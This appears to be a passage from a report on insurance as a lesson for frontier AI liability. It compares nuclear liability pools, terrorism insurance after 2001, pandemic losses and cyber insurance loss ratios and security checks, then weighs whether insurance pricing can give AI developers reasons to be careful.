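The Rasmussen estimate also looks too low for the reactors of the 1970s. At 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 517 reactor-years was only 2.6%. Even at the top of the report's uncertainty range, 1 in 4,000, the chance was 12%. Insurers were probably right to charge more than the report implied, but this doesn't show that they had a good estimate of the risk before the accident.

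### What the 1992 review measured

Taylor's *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (1992) compares reactors in the 1970s with reactors in the 1980s, but does not compare either group with insurers' premiums or the Rasmussen Report.

Staff under Taylor, the regulator's executive director, used near misses to estimate the risk of damage to a reactor's core. For each year, they added up the probabilities that serious incidents would have led to such damage. The total for 1979 was 1.05, almost all of it from Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant made up 93% of the total for 1975. The totals fell sharply in the 1980s because no incidents were as serious as these two, although less serious incidents continued at about the same rate.

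Taylor trusted the downward trend but warned of "large uncertainties" in the absolute frequency. The staff had used general failure rates where they lacked figures for a particular plant, and had left out earthquakes, floods and high winds. Their work is good evidence that reactors became safer, but it does not show whether 1 in 400 was a better estimate than 1 in 20,000.

According to an NRC briefing, this near-miss programme began after reviewers of the Rasmussen Report recommended making more use of operating data. The first study covered 169 incidents between 1969 and 1979, a period with only one core melt.

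### Peer inspections and the operators' mutual

Taylor credits rules adopted after Three Mile Island with much of the improvement in reactor safety. Operators made the backup cooling water system between 5 and 100 times more reliable. They also redesigned control rooms, and they rewrote emergency procedures so that staff could respond to a reactor's symptoms without first diagnosing the cause.

He also credits INPO's peer evaluations, which critically reviewed plants and spread good practice among operators. INPO tracked unplanned automatic shutdowns, analysed their causes and recommended ways to prevent them. By 1990 these shutdowns had fallen to an average of 1.6 per reactor a year, close to the industry's goal of 1.5. Taylor, who does not mention insurers, says nobody can measure how much of the overall improvement came from the regulator, INPO or individual companies.

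The retrospective charge gives operators a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. But the charge was only $5 million per reactor when the Three Mile Island accident happened, so fear of stricter regulation, or of public opposition to all reactors, may have been a stronger motive then.

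Operators also insure each other's property through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Three Mile Island had $300 million of property cover, far less than the cleanup cost, and the regulator later began to require such insurance. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and the mutual is the only company that sells this insurance. In 1981 the mutual could charge members up to five extra annual premiums after a bad loss, and Nuclear Mutual, a similar company, could charge up to fourteen. This allowed both to start with much less capital than an ordinary insurer.

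A mutual has to decide what to do about members that run their plants badly. Chernick and colleagues wanted their proposed pool to accept every operator, because otherwise the least safe ones might have no money to clean up. They recognised that this could discourage careful operators from joining and make the others less careful. They suggested charging riskier members more, but let the industry decide how to measure the risk.

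### Is the liability limit a subsidy?

Critics say the limit on liability makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, because the public bears the losses above the limit. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that the Act provided far too little money for a serious accident. They also objected that operators would pay most of their share only after an accident, which they called an "illusion of coverage". They wanted electric utilities to create their own compensation fund if private insurers would not sell enough coverage.

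The size of any subsidy depends on how likely the worst accidents are. If one caused $100 billion of damage to the public, about $84 billion would be above the limit. At an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor, the expected uncovered loss is $8.4 million a year for each reactor, nearly eight times the average premium. At 1 in a million, it is $84,000 a year. The 1 in 400 figure can't be used for this estimate because it includes accidents the size of Three Mile Island.

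The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* gives the industry's reply that governments act as insurer of last resort for nuclear power, as they do for other industries. That doesn't show the support is free, and an industry that could cause larger accidents would get more of it. A better reply is that removing the limit would not by itself give victims more money. An operator with $10 billion of assets could not pay $100 billion, while the Act can provide about $16 billion even if that operator goes bankrupt. Synapse Energy Economics' *Financial Insecurity*, which calls the early requirements "seriously inadequate", describes an increase in the amount available from $560 million to $9.3 billion.

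But collecting money from the whole industry weakens each operator's incentive to prevent accidents. After a $16 billion accident, the operator that caused it would owe the same charge per reactor as every other operator, about $166 million, on top of losing its plant. Without the limit on liability, it could lose all its assets. The Act is therefore better at compensating victims than at making the responsible company pay.

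### How frontier AI differs

The 95 reactors in the scheme are in known places, and damage from an accident spreads outwards from the plant, so the pool can use local population and property values to estimate the cost of a claim. An AI developer's model can cause harm anywhere someone uses it. Victims might also sue the company that built a product on the model, or the customer who used it, because no law channels all their claims to the developer's policy.

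A nuclear operator that causes an accident also loses an expensive reactor. An AI developer whose model helps criminals shut down a payments company may lose no equipment, and most of the damage falls on other people. Liability and insurance would therefore have to provide more of the developer's incentive to be careful than they do for a nuclear operator.

Reactor operators need a licence and must report serious incidents, and their plants run for decades. The regulator could therefore collect reports of near misses from the whole industry, find the weak parts and require changes at every plant. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, so reports of AI incidents would go out of date much sooner.

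Nuclear insurers may soon face a similar problem. The US government is trying to expand the reactor fleet and has ordered changes at the regulator (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026), so the pool may have to price advanced reactors with little or no operating history. The surcharges its engineers set for the first of these reactors would be better evidence of how insurers handle a new technology than the 1981 premiums, if someone records the surcharges before the first accident.

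## Terrorism in 2001 and the pandemic in 2020

Most American policies exclude nuclear accidents. Before September 2001, however, commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, out of roughly $80 billion of total damage, by Trout's figures. This was far more than any earlier attack had cost them. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models in the Insurance Sector* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) lists the ten costliest attacks for insurers of property and business interruption (income that a company loses while it cannot operate). Counting only those two kinds of cover, the 2001 attacks cost insurers $21 billion in 2005 dollars, and the next costliest, an Irish Republican Army (IRA) bomb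 near London's NatWest Tower, cost them $1 billion.

The industry could afford the loss from the September 11 attacks. *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Webel 2025) puts the loss at about $60 billion and the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers at the start of 2002 at $523 billion, both in today's money. Life insurers paid part of the loss, which was about 11% of that surplus. But insurers no longer knew what to charge for covering another attack.

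### Prices after the attacks

Many insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism, and those that still covered it raised their prices. Six weeks after the attacks, Chicago's chief financial officer told a Senate committee that the city's insurer had cancelled the war-and-terrorism liability cover for O'Hare and Midway airports, and that the replacement cost far more for a fifth of the cover (Knorr 2001, *Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr*). The table compares that price with others from the period.

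| Terrorism cover | Price | Rate on line |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago airports, before the attacks | $125,000 for $750 million | 0.017% |
| Chicago airports, October 2001 quote | $6.95 million for $150 million | 4.6% |
| Golden Gate Bridge, 2002 offer | $550,000 for $90 million | 0.6% |
| $20 million office building, 2002 | Nearly $1.5 million | About 7.5% |
| Stand-alone policies from three large insurers | Varied by building and location | 5–10% |

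The bridge figures come from the San Diego Tribune (2002), those for the office building from the Los Angeles Times (2002), and those in the last row from CFO magazine.

Chicago's rate rose about 278-fold. If the whole premium had gone to claims, the old rate would have paid for one total loss every 6,000 years, and the new rate for one every 22 years. Nobody could have learned in six weeks that an attack on the airports was 278 times more likely. Some of the increase was probably an ambiguity loading, and some reflected a shortage of capital. The Golden Gate Bridge's ordinary policy doubled in price to $1.1 million at its next renewal, even though it no longer covered terrorism and its liability limit had fallen from $125 million to $50 million.

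The bridge is a better example of free terrorism cover than the airports, because Chicago had already been paying a separate, very low price for it. The bridge's regular policy had included terrorism. After the 2001 attacks, an insurer would sell terrorism cover only if the bridge also bought $10 million of property cover for $1.2 million a year.

Trout and colleagues say the collapse of terrorism insurance "froze construction and grounded aviation", and warn that insurers could make an AI disaster worse by withdrawing in the same way. Webel is more cautious about 2001 and says only that some observers feared a wide economic effect. Those observers had some reason for concern because banks were demanding terrorism cover that property owners could hardly find.

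### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Congress responded in 2002 with a three-year programme. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and in return the government reimburses part of their claims without charging a premium in advance. Under the current terms, payment works as follows:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism. It must have caused more than $5 million of insured losses.
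2. Insured losses from certified attacks must pass a trigger of $200 million for the year.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible types of insurance.
4. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% and the insurer pays 20%.
5. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, the government pays nothing more, and neither do insurers that have met their deductibles.

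If an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums faces $700 million of claims from a large attack, it pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million. That comes to $300 million, and the government pays the other $400 million. If attacks caused $150 billion of insured losses in a year, policyholders would bear the last $50 billion. Many policyholders would also have no cover for a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack, because most commercial policies exclude that kind of damage whatever its cause.

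After a medium-sized attack, the government acts more like a lender than an insurer, because it must recover money through a surcharge on commercial policies. The surcharge must raise 140% of the gap between the losses insurers bear and a retention amount, which is $53.3 billion for 2025 or the total loss if that is smaller. If an attack cost $40 billion and insurers bore $25 billion, the government would pay $15 billion and later collect $21 billion. If an attack cost $90 billion and insurers bore $40 billion, the government would pay $50 billion but have to recover only about $19 billion.

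Terrorism cover became widely available again and cheaper. The median charge fell from over 7% of a company's property premium in 2003 to about 3% a decade later, and 30–35% of the cover still carries no specific charge. Webel suggests that some buyers get free cover because they appear to face little risk. Another reason may be that the government takes on much of the worst loss without charge, which makes the price a poor guide to how insurers see the risk.

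Insurers collected $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, or about $3.2 billion a year. That would pay for a repeat of the 2001 losses every 19 years, ignoring inflation, expenses and the government's share. The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the business has been very profitable, but 23 years without one are weak evidence about the right price. If an attack as costly as 2001 had a 1-in-19 chance of happening each year, there would still be a 29% chance of none in 23 years. If the annual chance were 1 in 50, that would rise to 63%.

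Congress meant the programme to last only until private insurers could price terrorism themselves, but has extended it four times. When it lapsed for 12 days around the start of 2015, exclusions that insurers had prepared took effect, which suggests that many still did not want the risk without government help. The programme now expires at the end of 2027. Both houses have voted to extend it to 2034 but must still reconcile their bills, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026).

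### Models of deliberate attacks

Modelling firms began selling terrorism models about a year after the attacks. According to Insurance Journal (2002), RMS built its first model using advice from a terrorism research centre at the University of St Andrews, the defence publisher Jane's and the research organisation RAND, and an expert elicitation with senior US officials. AIR's experts listed terrorist groups and their aims, resources and past attacks to estimate how often and how severely each group might attack, then spread the threat across individual landmarks (Insurance Journal's *Experts Report Commercial Property Terrorism Modeling Getting Better* (2005)).

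The rest works much like a hurricane model. The software places an attack, such as a truck bomb, at each target on its list and calculates damage that decreases with distance.

Insurers also use the models without probabilities, to find places where they have insured too much property close together. A common check adds up the insured value within 250 metres of a point. Mitchell and Silke found that the result depends on the software. RMS's model uses circles that don't overlap, so a circle can include one building and miss another nearby. Suppose an insurer covers two towers 100 metres apart for $300 million each. If only one falls inside a circle, the insurer may think the most it can lose there is $300 million, when one bomb could cost it $600 million. The other two main models, Touchstone and Sunstone, position each circle to include as many insured buildings as possible, so they would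 put both towers in one circle.

The three models also differ in which attacks they include. RMS's model and Touchstone leave out bombs smaller than about 200 kilograms, while Sunstone includes small bombs and lone gunmen. Mitchell and Silke say such choices lead to significantly different projected losses. They relied on the modelling firms' own technical documents and found very little academic research on how well the commercial models work.

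Insurers have trusted the models more for limiting exposure than for setting prices. Business Insurance's *WTC attack drives efforts to quantify terrorism risks* (2006) reports an RMS executive's statement that virtually every insurer with much terrorism exposure used a model, but adds that the frequency of attacks remained unknown. An official report described by GlobeSt (2006) said insurers had made great progress in managing accumulation risk but had "limited confidence" in the models for evaluating their exposure. Even Gordon Woo of RMS, which sells one of the models, told Congress that in 2002, 2005 and 2007 there had been too little experience to give the models much weight (Woo, 2013).

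Unlike hurricanes, terrorists also choose their targets. When AIR put Washington DC in its highest risk tier, the city's insurance regulator complained that too little data existed to quantify human behaviour (Lyon, in *Modelling the unthinkable*). Webel adds that attackers change tactics, which makes precautions less effective. If one tower hires guards and attackers bomb its neighbour instead, an insurer that covers both saves nothing by giving the first a discount for its guards. An insurer of several AI developers could have the same problem if better safeguards on one developer's model led criminals to switch to another's.

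### Two kinds of insurer in the pandemic

Life insurers expected pandemics, and Trout says they came through COVID-19 fairly well. They use records of past epidemics and models of how disease spreads to estimate how many additional policyholders might die. Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, also counts pandemics in setting how much capital they must hold. A life insurer with a million policies of $100,000 each would lose $150 million in a pandemic that killed an additional 0.15% of its policyholders, and it could calculate that amount and set it aside in advance.

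That doesn't prove the models were accurate. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, while life insurance mainly covers people of working age, so insurers could have done well even with a poor estimate of total deaths.

Business interruption insurers took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns or the resulting breaks in supply chains. They usually pay claims for events such as fires. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 restaurants for up to $300,000 of lost income each, and fires close 50 of them in a normal year, costing the insurer $15 million. A government order that closes all 10,000 could cost it $3 billion, as much as 200 normal years of claims.

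Many of these insurers thought their policies excluded pandemics, but some courts ruled against them. The UK Supreme Court mostly sided with policyholders in a 2021 test case, while most American courts sided with insurers. An insurer could therefore have estimated the chance of a pandemic correctly and still charged the wrong price because it had misjudged what its policy covered.

### Recognised and unrecognised risks

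Trout concludes from these cases, and from cyber and nuclear insurance, that insurers price a risk competently if they recognise it, even when they are unsure of its probability or size, but fail badly when they have not considered it at all. He counts pandemic deaths among the risks insurers had recognised, and the scale of the 2001 attacks and the pandemic's effects on business interruption and cyber insurance among those they had not considered. He adds that governments and other businesses did not foresee the latter either.

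If this is right, it is encouraging for AI insurance, which Trout's employer sells, because people have discussed AI catastrophes at length. But the claim is hard to test if someone decides only after a loss whether insurers had recognised the risk, because any failure can then be attributed to an unrecognised risk. Trout's account of the pandemic has this problem, since an insurer that believes it has excluded pandemics has clearly considered them.

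If a risk counts as recognised when insurers knew about it beforehand, Trout's claim has several counterexamples. Florida's insurers knew about hurricanes, but Hurricane Andrew bankrupted at least 11 of them. Satellite insurers knew that rockets fail, but in 1977 they charged 6% to insure launches that had been failing about 15% of the time. Bond insurers existed to cover defaults, but they badly underestimated them before 2008. Trout could reply that these insurers had not recognised how large or correlated the losses could be. But if a known risk counts as unrecognised whenever the loss is larger than expected, no large loss could count against his claim.

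His measure of success, the loss ratio, is also a weak test of catastrophe pricing, because it mostly reflects whether a catastrophe has happened yet. It is more useful for frequent claims. He says insurers usually aim for a loss ratio of 40–60%, and that a ratio below 40% suggests they are charging too much. American terrorism insurers have paid no significant claims since 2003, so by that measure they have overcharged every year. But a correctly priced policy against a 1-in-50-year attack would also have a loss ratio of zero in most years.

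A fairer test would classify risks before any loss occurred. A risk would count as recognised if an insurer had named it in a policy, exclusion, scenario or capital calculation. The insurer would also have to state the largest loss it expected, and researchers could then compare many of these estimates with later losses. AI insurers could start keeping these records now, though results for catastrophes would take a long time to arrive.

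### Who knew, and why it did not reach the price

Some insurers had recognised terrorism as a catastrophe risk nine years before the 2001 attacks. In 1992 an IRA bomb near London's Baltic Exchange caused about £800 million of damage. Within months, large European reinsurers announced that their standard policies would exclude terrorism from January 1993, and the Association of British Insurers advised its members to exclude it from commercial policies. The British government then agreed to pay 90% of future claims that the premiums collected could not cover. A bomb damaged the World Trade Center in 1993, but Trout notes that earlier attacks of this size had little effect on American insurers.

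Past losses may have misled insurers. Apart from the 2001 attacks, the attacks on Mitchell and Silke's list cost property insurers about $4.5 billion over three decades, or roughly $150 million a year worldwide. An actuary using those figures could reasonably have decided that terrorism losses were too small to charge for separately. An insurer that charged for terrorism cover would also have risked losing customers to competitors that included it free. And insurers had not modelled how much insured property was concentrated in central Manhattan, so they did not know how much a single attack there could cost.

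Life insurers had models of the pandemic disease, but business interruption insurers did not reflect that knowledge in their prices. They also needed to predict how governments would respond to the disease. An underwriter could likewise overlook the government's response to AI by considering only the harm an AI model does directly. If a government ordered a developer to switch off a dangerous model, thousands of companies that relied on it could lose income on the same day, and some might claim under policies whose underwriters had never thought about AI.

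## What cyber insurance data show about pricing and security checks

Cyber insurance pays for losses such as data breaches, ransomware (malware that locks a company's files until it pays) and the lawsuits that follow. It resembles frontier AI liability in that the technology changes quickly and a fault in one widely used product can hurt thousands of companies at once. But cyber insurers also have a record of results. US regulators have collected their premiums and claims since 2016, and insurers received nearly 50,000 claims in 2024, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). (NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators.)

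### How insurers set early prices

American insurers have to file many of their rates with state regulators and explain them. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) read cyber filings for *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*. In these filings, some insurers admitted that they had little or no loss data of their own. They took rates from competitors' filings or from other kinds of liability insurance, estimated losses from published reports, or relied on their underwriters' judgement.

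Some small businesses paid a flat rate. For larger buyers, insurers usually started with a base premium that depended on revenue or assets, then multiplied it by factors for the industry, the policy limit and the deductible. Only some insurers also adjusted for the company's security. Suppose the base premium is $5,000, the industry factor is 1.2 and the limit factor is 1.5. The company pays $9,000, or $8,100 if it gets 10% off for good security. A company half its size with weak security might still pay much less, because its base premium would be lower.

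Discounts have since grown. Trout and colleagues, whose report Romanosky co-authored, say that cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off premiums for excellent security. But most policies are small. NAIC's figures imply an average premium of about $2,500 for a primary cyber policy in 2024. The full discount would save the average buyer about $630 a year, which doesn't pay for much security. A company with a $1 million premium would save $250,000, which could pay for a security hire.

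### Loss ratios from 2017 to 2025

The figures for 2017 to 2021 in this table come from NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022), and those for 2022 and 2023 from Aon's *2023 U.S. Cyber Market Update*. The last two come from the rating agency AM Best, as reported by Reinsurance News. The sources don't cover exactly the same insurers, so small differences between their figures mean little.

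| Year | US cyber loss ratio | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32% | NotPetya and WannaCry attacks |
| 2018 | 35% | |
| 2019 | 45% | |
| 2020 | 67% | Ransomware surge |
| 2021 | 66% | Ransomware surge, sharp price rises |
| 2022 | 45% | |
| 2023 | 42% | |
| 2024 | 49% | CrowdStrike outage, prices falling |
| 2025 | 53% | Prices still falling |

NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, cost insurers about $3 billion. Trout concludes that insurers had priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well, because the cyber loss ratio stayed low that year. But US-based insurers collected only $1.89 billion in cyber premiums that year, so their loss ratio would have been over 150% if their cyber policies had paid for NotPetya. Most of the cost must have fallen on other kinds of policy or on insurers abroad. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed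 $1.4 billion under its property policies and spent years in court over it. This was silent coverage, so the low cyber loss ratio doesn't show whether insurers had charged for the risk.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers worldwide, is a slightly better test. Trout cites estimates that it cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. That is 3–10% of the nearly $15 billion in cyber premiums collected worldwide that year, a loss they could absorb without raising prices. CrowdStrike also fixed the fault quickly, and no attacker was trying to make it worse.

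Ransomware was much more expensive. Tokio Marine HCC (2023), a cyber insurer, thinks the market probably lost money on stand-alone cyber policies in both 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, because companies sent staff home before securing remote access, so he counts these losses as a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk. The pandemic probably made the losses worse, but the loss ratio had already risen from 32% to 45% by 2019, so claims were growing faster than premiums before the pandemic began.

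Insurers raised prices quickly, but the increases took time to affect the loss ratio. US-based insurers wrote 75% more premium in 2021 than in 2020, yet the ratio hardly moved. One reason is that an insurer earns a premium gradually over the life of the policy, and the loss ratio counts only the earned part. An insurer that sells a one-year policy for $12,000 at the start of October has earned only $3,000 by the end of December. Insurers wrote $4.8 billion of premium in 2021 but earned $3.6 billion.

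The loss ratio then fell mainly because customers paid more. The average premium per policy, calculated from NAIC's figures, rose from about $690 in 2020 to $1,850 in 2022. If the cost of claims per policy had stayed the same, the loss ratio would have fallen from 67% to about 25%. It fell only to 45%, so the cost of claims per policy rose by well over half. Part of that rise reflects a shift from small add-on covers to full cyber policies.

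Insurers also tightened their terms during these years. NAIC reports that they often cut limits to between $1 million and $3 million, capped ransomware coverage, and examined applicants' security more closely. These changes came at about the same time as the price rises, so the national figures can't show how much the security checks contributed.

By early 2026, cyber insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), even though the loss ratio had risen for two years. Satellite insurers also cut their prices in the 1970s, after a run of successful launches. Cyber insurers have far more claims to learn from than satellite insurers had then, but they still compete on price.

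### What a cyber catastrophe would cost

Published estimates of the losses from a cyber catastrophe run from about $20 billion to more than $1 trillion. Much of this range comes from mixing insured losses, which insurers would pay, with economic losses, which also include everyone else's. Trout collected the estimates in this table.

| Year | Area | What the estimate measures | Billions |
|---|---|---|---|
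| 2014 | World | Insured loss, unspecified probable maximum | £20 |
| 2019 | US | Insured loss, chosen scenarios | $23.8 |
| 2022 | UK | Insured loss, chosen scenarios | £29 |
| 2023 | US | Insured loss, 1-in-250-year | $30 |
| 2015 | US | Economic loss over five years, chosen scenarios | $1,024 |
| 2018 | World, financial sector only | Economic loss, 1-in-100-year | $270–350 |
| 2023 | US | Economic loss over five years, chosen scenarios | $1,100 |

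Trout suggests that the estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten after allowing for differences in definition. The insured losses look close to each other, but this is partly a coincidence, because the British figure is about as large as the American ones even though Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size. Some of the estimates include a probability, but others only describe a scenario, which an insurer can't convert into an annual price without deciding how likely it is.

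The gap between insured losses and total losses is more reliable. The insured loss of $30 billion is less than 3% of the loss in the $1.1 trillion scenario from the same year. Many companies have no cyber policy, and existing policies have limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers only 1–10% of cyber losses across the economy. Likewise, an AI insurer could estimate its own worst loss reasonably well even if nobody had a good estimate of the harm to the public.

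As with terrorism insurance, loss ratios are almost no help in checking these figures until a catastrophe happens. A $30 billion loss with a 1-in-250 chance of happening each year would add $120 million to US insurers' expected annual losses, or 1.2% of the $9.84 billion of premiums they collected in 2023. If the true chance is 1 in 25, it would add $1.2 billion, or 12%. But even then, there is a 72% chance of getting through eight years without such a loss.

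Insurers also pass much of their cyber risk to reinsurers. NAIC cites research that they ceded 50–65% of global cyber premiums in 2022, and a broker's estimate that the five largest cyber reinsurers have about 62% of that market. If a few of them lost confidence in their catastrophe models, the supply of cover could shrink quickly, as it did for terrorism in 2001.

### Do security checks predict claims?

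An insurer can ask a company about its security, scan the company's systems from outside, or refuse to cover it unless it has certain safeguards. Each check is useful for pricing only if companies that do well on it later have fewer or smaller claims.

Questionnaires are the oldest method. Trout and colleagues say that applicants often answer them wrongly, through misunderstanding or on purpose, and the answers can be out of date within months. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer hit by ransomware. The company had said that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers said the company had protected only its firewall this way, not the server that the attackers used.

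Some questionnaire answers predict incidents. In a 2023 report, the broker Marsh McLennan, which sells cyber policies and security advice, compared companies' answers with its claims data. Companies that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off features they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Multi-factor authentication made companies only 1.4 times less likely to have one, a reduction of about 29%, and only if they used it everywhere it mattered. Companies that take one precaution usually take others, so these figures probably overstate what each precaution achieves by itself. An insurer can still use them to set prices, since it only needs to predict which companies will claim, but to tell customers what to spend money on, it needs to know what causes the difference.

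A Microsoft study found a much larger effect for the same safeguard. Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) estimated that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% among business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. Microsoft sells both the accounts and the authentication, but both results can be right because Meyer and colleagues measured the risk to one account, while Marsh McLennan measured the risk to a whole company. An attacker who can't get into one account can look for another without the protection, trick an employee or exploit a flaw in the company's software. A test of one AI safeguard could mislead an insurer in the same way if criminals had other ways to misuse the model.

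Outside scans don't depend on the applicant's honesty. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, collected 258 measurements of organisations' networks, such as badly configured servers and spam coming from their addresses. They trained a statistical model on these measurements and tested it against more than 1,000 reported security incidents. It correctly flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident, and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not. (Two of the researchers were connected with QuadMetrics, a company that sold security forecasts.)

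Suppose 100 out of 10,000 companies will have an incident in the next year. The model flags 90 of them, along with 990 companies that won't have one. A flagged company therefore has about an 8% chance of an incident, and an unflagged one about 0.1%. An insurer that refused every flagged company would turn away 11 safe companies for each one that would have an incident. But it could justify charging flagged companies many times more than unflagged ones, so a maximum discount of 25% seems small.

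The results may be worse in practice because the incidents came from public databases, which omit those that companies don't disclose, and because attackers change their methods. A scan also can't detect internal safeguards such as backups, and a good backup may be the difference between a ransomware loss of $20,000 and one of $20 million. Still, this is much better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because it is based on later incidents rather than the company's own answers.

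Cyber insurers have increasingly made safeguards a condition of cover. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says they have reached a consensus on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. A requirement can change behaviour more than a discount because a company that doesn't comply could lose its cover altogether. Requiring a safeguard also makes its effect harder to study, since an insurer whose customers all use multi-factor authentication can no longer compare their claims with those of customers who don't.

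### Do the same insurers keep doing well?

Trout and colleagues argue that good underwriting and loss control pay off. They ranked the 20 largest US cyber insurers by loss ratio and found that the best-performing quarter of insurers had ratios consistently more than 20 points below the market's, and 29 points below on average over several years. They also report that the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 points in 2020, during the ransomware surge, as one would expect if careful insurers coped better.

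Their figures match NAIC's tables only if one re-sorts the insurers every year, so the best quarter is a different group each time. Some gap would then appear even if all the insurers were equally good. If each had a true loss ratio of 52% and its yearly result varied by chance with a standard deviation of 25 points, the best five would average about 22% and the worst five about 82%. The actual averages in 2024 were 24% and 85%. The wider gap in 2020 is also weak evidence, because luck makes more difference in a year with more large claims.

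If skill matters, the same insurers should do well repeatedly. This table shows results for seven insurers, using the 2021 and 2024 figures above and 2023 figures from the NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024).

| Insurer | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | 16% | 11% | 12% |
| Beazley | 39% | 18% | 9% |
| AXIS | 105% | 38% | 27% |
| Travelers | 73% | 22% | 54% |
| CNA | 88% | 36% | 75% |
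| Arch | 9% | 58% | 42% |
| Berkshire Hathaway | −0.5% | 47% | 86% |

Berkshire Hathaway had the lowest loss ratio of the 20 largest insurers in 2021 and one of the three highest in 2024. (A loss ratio can be negative when an insurer decides that earlier claims will cost less than it expected.) Starr's ratio rose from 0% in 2023, the lowest of the group, to 96% in 2024, the highest.

Four of the five insurers with the lowest loss ratios in 2023 were still among the 20 largest in 2024. Their average loss ratio was 31 percentage points below the average for the 20 largest in 2023 and 11 points below it in 2024. Hartford and Beazley accounted for all of the remaining advantage.

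Fifteen insurers appear in all three tables. The correlation between their rankings was 0.41 for 2021 and 2023, 0.36 for 2023 and 2024, and 0.09 for 2021 and 2024. A correlation of 1 would mean they ranked in the same order in both years, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. With only 15 insurers, even 0.41 could easily be due to chance.

Hartford and Beazley were among the best four of these 15 insurers in all three years. If the order were random each year, there would be only about a 2% chance of two or more insurers doing that. So some insurers probably have a lasting advantage, although picking out these two after seeing the results makes them look more exceptional than they are.

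Better loss control is only one possible explanation for a lower loss ratio. An insurer could cut its ratio from 60% to 40% by charging 50% more for the same claims. It could also choose different customers. Aon found that the smallest buyers had lower loss ratios than larger ones, according to *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends*. Insurance Journal reported in 2026 that Chubb's cost per claim also differed by company size, staying stable for small and medium-sized companies but rising sharply for large ones. Beazley's US figures also left out business that it booked through an offshore company until 2025.

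Trout and colleagues give one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on loss ratios. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured companies and by 250% across the economy. This is encouraging, but insurance may not explain the whole difference. Companies that buy it may already take security more seriously, and insurers turn away some of the worst applicants.

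A cyber insurer could test whether warnings prevent claims by scanning all its customers, sending warnings to a randomly chosen half, and comparing the two groups' later claims. In 2024 there was roughly one claim for every 90 policies. At that rate, if warnings prevented a fifth of claims, the insurer would need about 32,000 customers in each half to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Large cyber insurers could do this in a year. Insurers of frontier AI developers never could, because there are so few developers, so they would have to rely on results from smaller AI risks or from cyber.

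### From cyber to frontier AI

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will make AI safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, they use the record of cyber insurance to argue that insurers struggle to tell how risky a particular company is, and so base premiums mostly on easily checked facts such as size and industry. They also don't think cyber insurers have improved security much, and they expect AI liability insurers to have the same trouble. If a developer pays the same premium whether or not it tests its models carefully, insurance gives it no reason to test them.

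Liability insurers can also save money without preventing harm. Trout, who disagrees with much of the sceptics' case, accepts that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company. This avoids creating evidence of negligence, but the company learns less about how to prevent another attack.

Trout's main reply is that a coarse price can still discourage risky activity. A developer that releases its models more widely will pay more, even if the insurer can't judge its safeguards. He points to cyber insurance, where prices based on company size and industry have kept overall loss ratios under control. In this view, the AI industry as a whole would slow down somewhat and would have a reason to show insurers that its products are safe.

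This is right in principle, but it has side effects. Suppose a careful developer's model causes an expected $1 of harm per thousand uses and a careless developer's causes $3. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both $2. The careless developer pays for only two-thirds of the harm it causes, so it still expands too much. The careful developer pays for twice the harm it causes, so it expands too little. Total use may fall, but the more dangerous model could account for a larger share of it.

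The price also has to be large enough to influence a developer's decisions. The $200 million layer in the earlier example cost $17.5 million a year before expenses. That is less than a tenth of 1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion of revenue, and would hardly affect when it released a model. Coarse prices would restrain developers only if developers had to buy far more cover.

Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums on how much customers use an AI system, because revenue and headcount are crude measures of exposure. That would work well for common failures such as bad advice from a chatbot, which should roughly double if use doubles. But these premiums would barely reflect the risk of a catastrophe, which might come from one criminal who uses a model a few hundred times, or from a model that the developer has not released.

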